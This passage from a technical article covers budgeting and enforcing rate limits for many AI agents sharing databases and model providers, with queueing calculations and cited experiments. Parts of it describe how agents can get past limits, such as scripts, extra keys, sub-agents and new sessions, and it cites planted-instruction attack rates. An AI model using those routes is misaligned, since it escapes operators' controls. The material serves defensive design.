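The operator can keep most of the benefit by adding a second limit. Each agent may send up to 10 requests a second, but all together may send no more than 200. On a normal day the shared limit rarely takes effect, since more than 20 agents are active only 0.08% of the time. After an outage, when all 100 are active, each gets 2 requests a second, the same as before overselling. The agents then work more slowly, but the database receives no more than the planned load.

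### Testing the numbers

The operator should also check what happens if the assumptions change. The waits in the table come from Kingman's formula with a c_a² of 9. Each agent has the original budget of 2 requests a second, including retries, unless the table lists a different one.

| Situation | Requests per second | Utilisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 700 | 70% | average wait of 12 ms |
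| Twice as many agents | 900 | 90% | average wait of 45 ms |
| A quarter of capacity lost | 700 | 93% | average wait of 93 ms |
| Half of capacity lost | 700 | 140% | backlog grows by 200 a second |
| All agents active with 10 a second each | 1,500 | 150% | backlog grows by 500 a second |
| The same, with a shared limit of 200 | 700 | 70% | average wait of 12 ms |

If the database loses half its capacity, other traffic alone uses all of the remaining 500 requests a second, so even an agent budget of zero leaves utilisation at 100%. The operator would have to shed some of the other traffic as well. Keeping the fixed budget adds 12,000 requests to the backlog in a minute. Once full capacity returned, the database could clear them in 40 seconds, but by then many callers would have timed out. If other callers make up to three attempts each, their 500 calls a second can become as many as 1,500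 requests a second, and the overload can sustain itself even though every agent has stayed within its budget.

The plan still works after a loss of up to 30% of capacity, or up to 25% if other callers retry a tenth of their calls. An operator who needs it to work after a loss of half must either buy more capacity or lower the agents' budget when the loss occurs.

A failure elsewhere can have the same effect as lost capacity. In an example from Google, one cluster fails and the load on another rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests a second, more than it can handle. If other traffic to the example database also rose by a fifth, from 500 to 600, utilisation would reach 80% and the average wait would reach 20 milliseconds.

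Doubling the number of agents does not overload the database but makes the wait nearly four times as long. The longest delay from simultaneous bursts doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. To restore the original plan, the operator has to halve every agent's rate. Sub-agents can cause the same problem without the operator noticing. If each of the 100 agents starts five sub-agents, and every agent and sub-agent gets its own bucket, the 600 buckets together allow 1,200 requests a second.

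With a shared limit, adding agents doesn't increase the database's load, but it makes the agents wait more often. When 200 agents each have an oversold budget of 10 a second, more than 20 are active about 44% of the time, and the limit then slows all of them.

### Measuring capacity

Every figure so far depends on the database completing 1,000 requests a second. To measure capacity, an operator raises the load in steps, records goodput and delay at each step, and notes where goodput stops rising or delay exceeds the goal. The result applies only to the kind of work tested.

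Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, compared test workloads while setting up four large open models. They first replayed public traces of agent traffic at eight increasing levels of concurrency, until performance degraded. Then they ran agents on benchmark tasks with the models they planned to deploy, recorded every call in full, and replayed those sessions in the same way. With the recorded sessions, the servers handled only about half as many concurrent sessions as with the public traces before performance degraded, and reached about 60% of the throughput per processor.

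An error of that size would make the example budget too high. If the operator had measured 1,000 requests a second with an unrepresentative workload, and the real capacity was 600, the planned 700 would overload the database every day.

Replaying recorded sessions also makes tests comparable. In one of the two sets of tasks that Gretz and colleagues ran again with live agents, the most demanding 5% of sessions used at least 4.98 times as many input tokens as in the original recording. In replays, the corresponding figure was at most 1.18. An operator who tests a new configuration with live agents may therefore mistake a change in the agents' behaviour for a change in capacity. Operators should also expect this variation in production, where the agents are live.

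Recorded sessions revealed a fault that had not shown up with the public traces. All sessions from one benchmark began with the same long text, and the router sent most of them to the few servers that had already cached it, leaving the others almost idle. A cluster's capacity can therefore be much lower than one server's capacity multiplied by the number of servers. No single benchmark matched the traffic on the finished system, so Gretz and colleagues recommend recording several.

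A capacity in requests per second also becomes wrong when some requests start to use far more or less of the system's resources, which can happen suddenly after a software update. Google's engineers "learned this lesson the hard way", according to *Handling Overload*, which recommends measuring capacity in the resources that requests use, such as processor time. Airbnb limits traffic to its key-value store in request units that reflect the resources each request uses, a form of weighted permits. In the example, the operator could give agents 20% of the database's processor time instead of 200 requests a second.

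The resource that runs out first can also change. Chang and colleagues found that the slowest part of an agent system shifted with the type of request, the size of documents, the model and the hardware. In one test, serving four requests at a time instead of one moved the bottleneck from the tools to the model. Changing the model or a tool is therefore a reason to measure again.

### The cost of a budget set too low

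A cautious budget leaves capacity unused. At 70% utilisation, the example database could complete another 300 requests a second. Some of this spare capacity prevents long waits, but an operator who overestimates c_a² or the likely loss of capacity pays for more of it than the service needs.

Dividing the budget into small equal parts wastes more of it. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of all requests. Suppose demand is equally uneven across the 100 agents and adds up to the 181 first attempts a second that the budget allows. Five agents would then need about 20 attempts a second each, while the others would average 0.8. If each agent is capped at 1.8 a second, those five get a total of 9 a second instead of about 100, and all the agents together use only half of the budget. The real imbalance in rates may be smaller, because some of the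 busiest sessions probably lasted longer rather than sending requests faster.

DynamoDB had this problem with its partitions. When a partition grew too busy, the system split it and divided its throughput limit between the parts. Suppose a partition with a limit of 1,000 requests a second receives 900, and the system splits it into two halves with limits of 500 each. If 80% of the requests are for data in one half, that half receives 720 a second and rejects 220, although the total is still below the original limit. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) report in *Amazon DynamoDB* that automatically raising the limits of busy partitions removed more than 99.99% of the rejections caused by such uneven demand.

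Giving each agent its own small limit causes waiting even when demand is equal across agents. A limiter that releases 1.8 requests a second behaves like a slow server, so Kingman's formula applies to it too. If an agent's requests arrive independently and use 90% of its limit, and the bucket stores no spare permits, the requests wait an average of 2.5 seconds before they reach the database. If all 100 agents shared one limit of 181 requests a second at the same utilisation, the average wait would be 25 milliseconds.

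Waiting at the limiter also keeps sessions open longer, so a tight database budget can overload the model server, just as a slow database can. If two sessions start every minute and forced sequencing adds two minutes to each, four more sessions are in progress at any time.

An operator can check whether a budget is too low by recording the database's utilisation whenever the limiter delays an action. Delays at 90% utilisation protect the database, but frequent delays at 55% mean that agents are waiting while the database has spare capacity.

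## Enforcing budgets across many agents

In the last section's example, 100 agents share a limit of 200 requests a second. The limit holds only if some software counts all their requests together and can block any that would exceed it. Where that software runs determines what it can count and how an agent might get around it.

### Where a limit can sit

An operator can set a limit in the agent's prompt, the agent framework, a gateway (a proxy that forwards agents' calls to models and tools) or the service that receives the calls.

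| Place | What it can count | What it misses | How an agent gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | tool calls in the model's own history | retries by the library and framework, other agents | by ignoring or misreading the instruction |
| Agent framework | turns and tool calls in one process | retries inside the library, other processes | by running code that calls the service directly |
| Gateway | every request that passes through it, retries included | which session sent a request, unless it carries a label | by using a route that avoids the gateway |
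| Receiving service | all requests to that service | the caller's task and its use of other services | by using more accounts or keys |

An instruction such as "make at most ten database calls" may change what a model does, but it doesn't enforce a budget, because nothing stops the eleventh call. A model that tries to follow the instruction can't keep an accurate count, because its history doesn't show every request. In the earlier order example, the history showed three failed calls when the database had received 27 requests. Text that an agent reads during its work can also override the instruction. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 13 frontier models in which attackers made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions this way. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. It is still useful to tell an agent how many calls it has left, so that it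 can save them for the important steps.

An agent framework can limit the number of tool calls, but a coding agent with a terminal can write a script that queries the database a thousand times, and the framework will count running it as one call. A gateway counts all thousand queries if the script has to go through it. The operator can ensure this by keeping the database password in the gateway and not giving it to the agents.

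Limiting requests at the gateway is not enough when a single request may start an agent that makes hours of model and tool calls. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* warns that customers can get around a gateway limit through long-running operations. It therefore recommends separate limits for each customer on incoming requests, simultaneous model calls, memory and tool calls.

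### Whose budget an action uses

Gateways usually count usage by API key, the credential that identifies a caller. Microsoft argues that this is the wrong unit for controlling an agent's costs, because one session may make calls through several keys, providers and processes, and the gateway receives them only as separate requests. Its TokenOps system gives each session an identifier and passes it along with every call, including calls by sub-agents in other processes. One shared ledger adds up the spending and records which agent and which step caused it. The software that starts the session has to supply the identifier, because if the model could choose it, an agent could reset its count by inventing a new one.

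TokenOps can check a budget strictly by reading the shared ledger before every call, but this adds a network round trip. By default, it reads a local copy, which is faster but can be out of date, and updates the shared ledger just after the call. If five sub-agents each see the same $0.30 left and each start a call that costs $0.25, they spend $1.25 in total. A strict check prevents this only if it reserves the money in the same step, since otherwise all five could read the ledger before any of them writes to it.

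TokenOps also detects sessions that make no progress. When an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, the system adds a correction to the agent's input. If that fails, it halts the session until an operator resumes it. The system follows fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether to stop itself, but these rules cannot measure whether the spending produced a correct answer.

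Most actions should count against several budgets at once. A cap on each session stops a runaway task, a share for each team keeps one team from crowding out another, and an overall limit protects the database. An action goes ahead only if all three budgets have room.

### Sub-agents, extra keys and new sessions

An agent can multiply its allowance without exceeding any single limit. Giving sub-agents separate buckets raises its total rate, as in the last section's example, and using three keys with separate limits triples it. Switching models can also raise the total. Anthropic, for example, limits Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 separately, although Opus 4.5 to 4.8 share one limit. A framework that starts a helper for every file will multiply the allowance automatically, without any bad intent.

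In Muruaga's design, budgets can only shrink when an agent delegates. A session starts with six ceilings, which include computing cost, irreversible effects and the depth of delegation. A sub-agent's ceiling B cannot exceed its parent's, and its starting count of used budget, U, cannot be lower than its parent's. So

B(child) − U(child) ≤ B(parent) − U(parent),

and the same holds at every later step of the chain. A gateway outside the model does this accounting, so an agent under an attacker's control cannot hand its sub-agents more than it has left. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the software made the expected decision in all of them. A ceiling on depth also stops sub-agents from starting further layers of sub-agents.

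The proof covers one chain at a time, but an agent that starts five sub-agents creates five chains. Suppose a session is limited to 300 actions and its main agent has used 60 when it starts the five sub-agents.

| Rule | Most actions in the whole session |
|---|---|
| Each sub-agent gets a new budget of 300 | 1,800 |
| Each inherits the ceiling and the 60 used, then counts alone | 1,500 |
| The main agent divides the remaining 240 among all six | 300 |
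| All six draw on one shared counter | 300 |

The session stays within its cap only if the sub-agents split the budget or share one counter. A shared counter, like the shared pool in the database example, also needs a smaller cap on each sub-agent, for example 100 actions.

An agent that can start new sessions can also get around the cap, because each session comes with a new budget. One of Muruaga's test attacks similarly succeeded by splitting forbidden steps between two sessions, because each session began with a clean record. The operator therefore also needs a limit for each user or team that carries over between sessions.

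### When waiting calls block other work

In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) studied the problems that arise when calls that exceed their budget occupy worker slots while they wait. Workflow engines run multi-step jobs for many customers, or tenants, on a fixed number of these slots. A step normally keeps its slot until it finishes, even while it waits for a model provider. All the tenants share the provider's hard limits on requests and tokens, which apply to the whole organisation.

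Suppose the provider refuses three of a busy tenant's calls each second, and each call waits 7 seconds before it tries again. By Little's law, these waiting calls occupy 21 slots on average. If the engine has only 20, it cannot start other tenants' work, even work that doesn't use the provider. Kosorin and colleagues describe three common arrangements that lead to this:

- The client library retries, and the step keeps its slot during the wait.
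- The engine limits how fast it starts steps but does not react to the provider's refusals. Because it counts only requests, its limit may never take effect when tokens run out first.
- A gateway handles the retries and keeps the caller's connection open, so the step still occupies its slot.

The Backpressure system runs a check in the worker just before each call. If the budget has no room, the check returns how long it should take for enough permits to accumulate. The step then gives up its slot, and the engine sets a permanently stored timer that will restart the step, possibly on another worker.

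### One check for requests and tokens

Backpressure checks token buckets at three levels:

1. The organisation has one bucket for requests and one for tokens, which refill at the provider's limits.
2. Each priority class has a share of both limits and can borrow capacity that other classes leave idle.
3. Each tenant within a class has a bucket that measures its dominant share, meaning its use of whichever limit its calls consume the larger fraction of.

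A shared store checks and charges all the buckets in one indivisible step, so two workers cannot both spend the last permit.

Giving tenants equal numbers of calls can be unfair when their calls differ in size, as one of the tests shows. The provider allowed 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second. One tenant sent calls of 800 tokens, and two others sent calls of 80. With equal numbers of calls, the token limit would allow each tenant 12.5 calls a second, and the heavy tenant would use 83% of the tokens. With equal dominant shares, the heavy tenant would get 6.7 calls a second and the other two 26.7 each, so each tenant would use 44% of the limit it used most. In the experiment, the heavy tenant got 1.76 times its fair share with ordinary retries and 0.99 times with Backpressure. The light tenants got about half of their fair share with ordinary retries and about 80% with Backpressure.

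Backpressure has to estimate how many tokens a call will use beforehand, and it corrects the bucket afterwards. When answer lengths varied at random, the provider refused 39% of calls without these corrections and 6% with them. Reserving permits for the longest possible answer, as Bedrock does, lowered refusals to 3.6%.

### What the shared check changed

The main test had six tenants in three priority classes. Each low-priority tenant ran 16 jobs at once, and each high-priority tenant ran four. The simulated provider could handle 60 requests a second, and the classes were entitled to 50%, 30% and 20% of that capacity. Kosorin and colleagues ran each setup five times.

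| | Ordinary retries | Backpressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1 is ideal) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Calls refused by the provider | 23% | 4% |
| 95th percentile of high-priority call time | 3.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Average time a call held its slot | 0.71 s | 0.26 s |
| Successful calls per second | 55.5 | 49.6 |

The fairness score is Jain's index. If rᵢ is the service a tenant received divided by the service it was entitled to, then for n tenants the index is

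(Σrᵢ)² / (n × Σrᵢ²).

The fairness measure equals 1 when all tenants receive the same fraction of their entitlement. With ordinary retries, capacity went to whoever ran the most jobs. The high-priority class got about a quarter of its entitlement, and the low-priority class got more than two and a half times its own. Backpressure restored the intended order but not the exact proportions, with the classes making 41%, 36% and 23% of the successful calls. Borrowing between classes shifted some capacity to lower priorities.

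High-priority calls became roughly eight times faster at the 95th percentile, but this figure seems to leave out time spent waiting on the timer. The 95th percentile of that wait was 1.9 seconds, so the gain in total waiting time was probably smaller. Throughput fell by about 10% in this test, so an operator who cares only about total output might prefer ordinary retries.

A low refusal rate does not show that a limiter works well. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, had only 1.2% of its calls refused, but it completed 35.4 calls a second and did no more for the high-priority class than ordinary retries. The engine's own rate limit brought refusals down to 3.1%, yet high-priority calls were slightly slower than with ordinary retries.

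Backpressure's advantage was clearer when calls reached the provider's token limit before its request limit. With 400-token prompts, the provider could accept only about 30 calls a second, so the engine's limit of 60 never took effect. The provider refused 41% of calls with the engine's limit, 17% with LiteLLM and 6% with Backpressure. When the researchers removed Backpressure's token tracking, refusals rose to 38%.

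The simulated provider did not count refused calls against its limits, although some real ones do, so the test probably understates the harm from ordinary retries. Backpressure also depends on the operator knowing the provider's limits, on those limits staying constant and on nothing else using the account. If an employee runs a script with the same account, the buckets will show permits for calls that the provider would no longer allow. The results come from one workflow engine, Temporal, and do not show how the system would handle a real provider's changing behaviour. The check was fast, with a median time of 1.5 milliseconds in the shared store.

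### When the limiter itself fails

If a shared limiter crashes or becomes unreachable, the system can fail open and let every action through, which keeps agents working but leaves the services unprotected. It can also fail closed and refuse every action, which protects the services but stops the agents. Backpressure fails open and calls the provider without the limiter. Muruaga's gateway fails closed when it cannot verify an agent's authority or record the action.

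Failing open is most dangerous when a surge of traffic overloads both the limiter and the service, because the protection disappears while the load is high. In the database example, if the shared limit of 200 requests a second fails while each agent's own limit of 10 still works, the agents can again overload the database when they are all active. Failing closed avoids this but may end sessions that have already done hours of work. The waiting agents may also all resume at once when the limiter recovers.

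The better choice depends on the harm one extra action can do compared with the harm of a delay.

| Action | If the limiter fails |
|---|---|
| Reading files or searching code | let it through under a local limit |
| Ordinary model calls | let them through under a local limit, unless a spending cap must hold |
| Starting sub-agents | refuse, since each adds load for the rest of its session |
| Deleting data or sending payments | refuse |

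A local limit keeps most of the protection without the shared store. If each of the 100 agents falls back to a limit of 2 requests a second, their total stays at or below 200. Busy agents cannot use the capacity that idle agents leave unused, but only while the failure lasts. The operator has to know how many agents are running and update the fallback limit when that number changes.

When a bucket is missing, Backpressure creates a new one full of permits, so losing the stored counts gives every tenant a new burst. The effect is brief for a rate limit but would be more serious for a total cap, because a session that had used 290 of its 300 actions could take 300 more. Total caps therefore need storage that survives a restart.

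### What providers document

Providers usually report an exceeded limit with HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a Retry-After field. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* distinguishes this from code 529, which means that high traffic across all users has overloaded the service. A scheduler can respond to a 429 by holding back the agents that share the exhausted limit, but after a 529 it should slow all its calls to the service, since switching to a different key would only add to the overload.

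The main providers assign their limits to organisations or projects, not to individual agents:

- Anthropic sets limits for an organisation, which can set lower ones for its workspaces. The workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, which always applies. This is the same arrangement as overselling a budget under a shared cap.
- OpenAI sets limits for organisations and projects but not for users, and some groups of models share one limit.
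- AWS publishes quotas for each model and region, and Google has separate quotas for different operations, according to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*.

The operator therefore has to divide the allowance among its agents. Anthropic also says that its limits are maximums, not guaranteed capacity, so a plan that uses the whole allowance may still have requests refused.

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* says that failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limits. Suppose 20 agents share a limit of 200 requests a minute and each retries every 5 seconds. Together they send 240 requests a minute, which can keep them all locked out. If a gateway passes the Retry-After time one agent receives to the other 19, they can wait without each having to fail first.

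OpenAI offers spending alerts, which only notify the customer, and hard limits, which can block requests. At Anthropic, a request that exceeds a spending limit set by the customer usually returns code 400, while one that exceeds Anthropic's own monthly cap returns 429, the same code as for an ordinary rate limit.

*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), a proposed standard, defines two response fields that would let services tell callers about limits before they reach them. RateLimit-Policy describes the rule, such as 100 requests in 10 seconds, and RateLimit gives the remaining quota and the period it must cover. The fields can also describe a limit on simultaneous requests. Separate error types show whether the caller has exceeded its quota, the service's capacity has temporarily fallen, or the pattern of requests looks abnormal.

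These fields are hints, so a service may refuse a request even when it has reported permits to spare. If a response also contains Retry-After, the caller must follow that instead. Reading the fields too literally can cause a burst. Suppose a service allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, and the fields show that an agent has used none of them with 10 seconds left in the period. The agent might then send 1,000 requests a second, although the policy averages 10. Polli and colleagues recommend adding a limit over a shorter period.

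The proposal is still a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its May 2026 version was set to expire on November 24. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, found the design of the previous version sound but judged the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Providers use their own field names. Anthropic's responses, for example, report the limit, the amount left and the reset time for requests and for tokens.

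### Rate limits as a governance tool

Governments could also use providers' rate limits to restrict how much AI a customer can run. Ansari assessed this idea along with 19 other ways to govern models in use. He gave it the highest of four readiness ratings because all four providers examined already limit rates for billing, capacity and abuse prevention. A regulator could have providers lower a customer's quota without building new infrastructure.

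The rating describes whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop a determined opponent. Ansari considers rate limits adequate against users with few resources, whom they were designed to restrain. A user who spreads requests over many accounts gets an allowance for each one, just as an agent with several keys does. To prevent that, the provider must work out which accounts belong to the same person.

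Ansari judges rate limiting only partly effective against a state that runs AI systems itself, and judges none of the other 19 methods adequate. The argument for partial effectiveness is that such a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at a large scale. A state with enough hardware may not need one, because anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines sends no requests for a provider to limit.

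## Should budgets adapt to the system's health?

If the database in the earlier example loses half its capacity, a fixed agent budget adds 12,000 requests to its backlog in a minute. An adaptive budget would shrink instead, because a controller lowers it when measurements such as response times or errors get worse. The argument for adapting has four premises:

1. A service's capacity varies.
2. A fixed limit that is safe at full capacity is unsafe at half capacity.
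3. A controller can measure the service's health soon enough to act on it.
4. The limit acts on the work that causes the load.

Capacity clearly varies. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) estimated that their model server could sustain about 0.05 new sessions a second while its cache worked, but only 0.013 after the cache failed. An operator could set a fixed limit for the worst case, but on this server that would leave about three quarters of the normal capacity unused. In the database example, the worst-case budget would be zero, because other traffic needs all of the remaining half of the capacity.

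The claim about fixed limits holds for rate limits but not for fixed concurrency limits, which automatically reduce traffic when calls slow down. Whether the other two premises hold depends on how the controller works.

### Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

Most of the adaptive limits in this section use AIMD, which internet congestion control made standard. Slides published by USENIX describe a version for concurrency limits:

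1. Record how long each request takes.
2. Combine the times over a short period, for example into an average.
3. If the result is within the tolerance, raise the limit by 1.
4. If it is above the tolerance, multiply the limit by a fraction, such as 0.5.

Suppose a database slows down when it handles more than 24 calls at once. The controller starts with a limit of 20 and raises it by 1 each period. At 25, response times exceed the tolerance, and the controller halves the limit, rounding down to 12. The limit then climbs back to 25 over 13 periods. It averages about 18, so the agents get roughly three quarters of what the database could handle. Cutting the limit by 10% instead of half would keep the average above 23, but if the database lost half its capacity, the limit would need seven cuts instead of one to fall to 12.

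AIMD also evens out the shares of several callers. If two gateways have limits of 4 and 20, adding 1 to each leaves the difference at 16, but halving both reduces it to 8, and halving them again reduces it to 4. This works only if both gateways detect the congestion.

### Client-side throttling

Google's clients adapt to refusals instead of response times. Under the rule in *Handling Overload*, each client counts the requests its application attempted in the last two minutes and the requests the server accepted. It then blocks each new request with probability

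max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1)).

The client generally sends about K times as many requests as the server accepts, and Google usually sets K to 2. Suppose agents attempt 300 requests a second through one client, and the database accepts only 50. The client blocks two thirds of the requests and sends 100, of which the database refuses 50. If the agents' framework retries the blocked calls, raising the attempts to 600, the client blocks five sixths of them, and the database still receives 100.

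With K = 1.1, the client would send only 55 requests a second and the database would refuse 5. This wastes less of the database's capacity but slows recovery, because the client can detect new capacity only through the extra requests. If the database could suddenly accept everything, a client with K = 2 would be back at 300 requests a second in about a minute and a half, while one with K = 1.1 would take about 18 minutes.

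The method works poorly for clients that send few requests. If a client has made one request and the server refused it, the formula blocks the next one with probability one half. A single agent that queries a database a few times in two minutes has too little history for a good estimate, so a gateway that many agents share should keep the count.

### What late readings do

A controller that acts on old readings keeps raising the limit after trouble has begun and keeps cutting it after the trouble is over. In the next example, a database completes 100 requests a second, and a controller sets the agents' total request rate. Every second, the controller adds 10 to the rate if it reads an empty backlog and otherwise halves the rate. The table compares a controller that reads the current backlog with one whose reading is 3 seconds old.

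| Second | Rate, current reading | Backlog | Rate, late reading | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | 65 | 0 | 130 | 60 |
| 6 | 75 | 0 | 140 | 100 |
| 7 | 85 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 95 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| 9 | 105 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| 12 | 73 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 83 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With the late reading, the controller raises the rate three more times after the backlog forms. It then halves the rate six times, including three times after the backlog has cleared. The cycle repeats about every 18 seconds, and the agents use about 60% of the database's capacity, compared with about 75% when readings are current.

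If the rate rises by s each second and readings are d seconds old, the backlog before the first cut reaches about

s × (d + 1)(d + 2)/2.

This gives a backlog of 100 requests for a 3-second delay and 550 requests for a 9-second delay. The larger backlog takes 5.5 seconds to process, so callers with a 5-second timeout would start to retry.

Smaller steps reduce the overshoot in proportion but slow the recovery. The controller can also hold the rate after a cut until its readings show that the backlog has cleared. In the example, holding the rate raises average use to about 90% of capacity, although the backlog still peaks at 100. It would also delay a second cut if the database needed one.

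### Load that grows after admission

Current readings do not help if the load appears later. On a model server, each call takes up more memory with every token of its answer. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* gives the example of a server with room for 24 tokens. Each call takes 3 tokens of memory at first, then 4, then 5, and then finishes. The server holds one call of 4 tokens and one of 5, so it admits five new calls and is exactly full. One step later, the oldest call has finished, but the other six have grown and now need 25 tokens. The server has to evict a call, which must later start again.

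The paper proves that when all calls have the same length, a busy server that admits whatever fits at the moment almost always falls into growing oscillations, which can cut its throughput by up to half. The paper then uses a detailed simulator of a model server to compare this rule with a fixed cap on new calls.

| | Admit whatever fits | At most five new calls per round |
|---|---|---|
| Evictions | 2,232 | 0 |
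| Mean latency | 234 s | 190 s |
| Calls completed per second | 42.7 | 54.8 |

The fixed cap outperformed the rule based on memory readings, even though those readings were accurate and current. It did so because it allowed for growth in memory use that the readings did not yet include.

However, the researchers chose the cap by trying every value from 1 to 10 on the same workload, and the right value depends on that workload. For a server with room for M tokens, and calls with l₀ input tokens and l₁ output tokens, the most calls it can admit per round without evictions is

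2M/(l₁(2l₀ + l₁ + 1)).

With M = 2,000, l₀ = 10 and l₁ = 40, this is 1.64 calls per round. If the answers double in length to 80 tokens, the rate falls to 0.50, and a cap set for the shorter answers would admit more than three times as many calls as the system can handle.

### Choosing a signal and its thresholds

*CONCUR* applies AIMD to the number of agents that may use a model server at once. Its controller measures how full the server's cache is and what share of the agents' input is already in it. It raises the limit by two agents when the cache is less than 20% full. It halves the limit when the cache is more than 50% full and supplies less than 20% of the input. Otherwise the limit stays the same, so a full cache does not trigger a cut if it still supplies at least 20% of the input.

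*CONCUR* tested a batch of 256 agents on Qwen3-32B, an open model. On two processors, the batch took 2,527 seconds without control and 846 seconds with its controller. The controller also beat fixed caps of 30, 32, 64 and 128 agents. The smaller caps left memory unused in some phases, while 128 agents overfilled the cache as their histories grew.

The result depended heavily on the thresholds. The next table gives the times on eight processors.

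| Add agents below | Cut above | Time for the batch |
|---|---|---|
| No control | No control | 1,480 s |
| 20% full | 50% full | 362 s |
| 20% full | 60% full | 386 s |
| 20% full | 80% full | 1,898 s |
| 10% full | 50% full | 2,894 s |
| 30% full | 50% full | 779 s |
| 50% full | 50% full | 2,763 s |

Three of the six settings were slower than no control. With the lower threshold at 10%, the cache was seldom empty enough for the controller to admit more agents, so most of them waited. With the upper threshold at 80%, the controller reacted too late. The researchers describe congestion signals in model serving as "indirect and delayed", and these results show that a controller that responds to them poorly can be slower than no control. But on two processors, even the poor settings beat no control.

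*HiveMind* uses signals available to any caller. Its proxy adds 0.5 to the concurrency limit when the average response time is within a target, usually 2 or 3 seconds, and halves the limit when the average is above the target or a call fails. The limit never exceeds a fixed maximum, such as five calls for Anthropic's service. A circuit breaker stops all calls for 10 seconds if at least half of 20 recent calls failed.

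When ten or more agents shared a simulated provider, 73% to 100% of them failed without the proxy and at most 18% failed with it. Little of this improvement can be credited to AIMD. In a test with 11 agents, one failed when the researchers turned AIMD off and none failed with the complete system. But in another run of the same scenario, two of the 11 agents (18%) failed with the complete system, so a difference of one may be due to chance.

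Failed calls were also a poor signal of load in that test, because the simulated provider made 13% of calls fail at random. The controller therefore cut the limit about once every eight calls, no matter how lightly loaded the provider was. Response time has a similar weakness, because a call that produces a long answer is slow even on an idle server.

### The same sessions with and without a burst

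Huang and Liu's experiments are the best evidence on whether a limit acts on the work that causes the load. Independently of Lu and colleagues, they found the same kind of failure, in which a surge of sessions pushes histories out of a model server's cache.

The server ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one processor, with memory for 400,000 tokens of history. Each session made 25 model calls, and its history grew from 6,000 to 37,000 tokens. About two sessions started every minute, roughly 70% of the rate the server could sustain with a working cache.

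Huang and Liu ran the workload in pairs of 90-minute runs. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received a five-minute burst that raised arrivals to 2.5 times the normal rate. In nine of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end. In two pairs both runs did, and in one neither did. The burst therefore made the failure much more likely, but ordinary variation in traffic sometimes caused it too.

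In the degraded runs, the cache supplied only 10% to 13% of the input instead of 95%, and the server completed less than half as many calls as it should have. By the end, more than 100 sessions were open, compared with fewer than ten in the healthy runs. Huang and Liu then turned the cache off and added a similar number of extra sessions to a load the server could handle without it. The backlog shrank after the burst, which is strong evidence that the loss of the cache kept the overload going in the degraded runs.

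Waiting for traffic to fall would have been a slow remedy. When Huang and Liu lowered the arrival rate on collapsed servers, the remaining work shrank only at the lowest rate they tried, 0.006 sessions a second (a sixth of the normal rate). Even at that rate, the cache had not recovered when the run ended.

### Pausing sessions that have already started

In the recovery experiment, Huang and Liu collapsed the server with a four-minute burst and switched on a controller six minutes after the burst ended. They compared five policies:

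- **No control.**
- **A cap on new sessions.** New sessions wait while 16 are active, but sessions that have started continue.
- **AIMD based on response time.** The limit starts at 32 sessions, and every ten seconds the controller raises it, or halves it if the median call takes more than 15 seconds.
- **A tuned session cap.** The controller admits up to 14 sessions and pauses some if more than 17 are active. Huang and Liu derived these numbers from the healthy workload.
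- **A memory limit.** The controller adds up the histories of all active sessions, plus the longest answers they may receive. It admits sessions while the total is at most 75% of the server's memory for histories, and pauses some when it exceeds 95%.

The last three can pause a session between two of its calls. A paused session sends nothing, so the server can discard the session's history and use the space for other sessions. The paused session later resumes ahead of any new one, usually after the server has processed its history again. The table covers only runs that had already collapsed when control began.

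| Policy | Recovered | Time to recover | Sessions from the next 20 minutes that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 of 8 | – | 0% |
| Cap on new sessions | 2 of 8 | 21–23 min | 0–92% |
| AIMD based on response time | 5 of 7 | 14–25 min | 50–100% |
| Tuned session cap | 7 of 7 | at most 6 min | 100% |
| Memory limit | 7 of 7 | under 5 min | 100% |

The cap on new sessions usually failed because it did not affect the sessions that were already overfilling the cache. In the runs that Huang and Liu could compare directly, 29 to 48 sessions were open when control began, with 421 to 831 calls left to make. At the degraded rate of about 0.4 calls a second, those calls would take 18 to 35 minutes. The fourth premise is therefore false for a limit that applies only to new sessions, however well that limit tracks the system's health.

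The AIMD controller could pause sessions, which was the right thing to control, but it relied on an indirect signal. Its starting limit of 32 sessions was also well above the roughly 18 whose histories fit in memory. Huang and Liu call the controller a simplified stand-in for *CONCUR*, and a better-tuned version might have recovered faster.

Pausing does not add capacity. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model and sessions shaped like real coding tasks, the memory limit made the cache work again in every collapsed run. But at the lower of the two arrival rates tested, sessions still arrived slightly faster than the healthy server could finish them, so the queue kept growing.

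### Counting sessions or counting memory

The tuned cap performed almost as well as the memory limit because all the sessions were alike. Huang and Liu therefore ran a test, without a burst, in which later sessions were longer. New sessions began with 3,000 tokens of history for the first 30 minutes and 22,000 after that.

| Limit | Short sessions | After the change to long sessions |
|---|---|---|
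| 22 or 34 sessions | comfortable | collapsed in all four runs |
| 10 or 14 sessions | slowest tenth waited at least 0.7–13 minutes to start | no collapse |
| Total memory | no waiting | no collapse |

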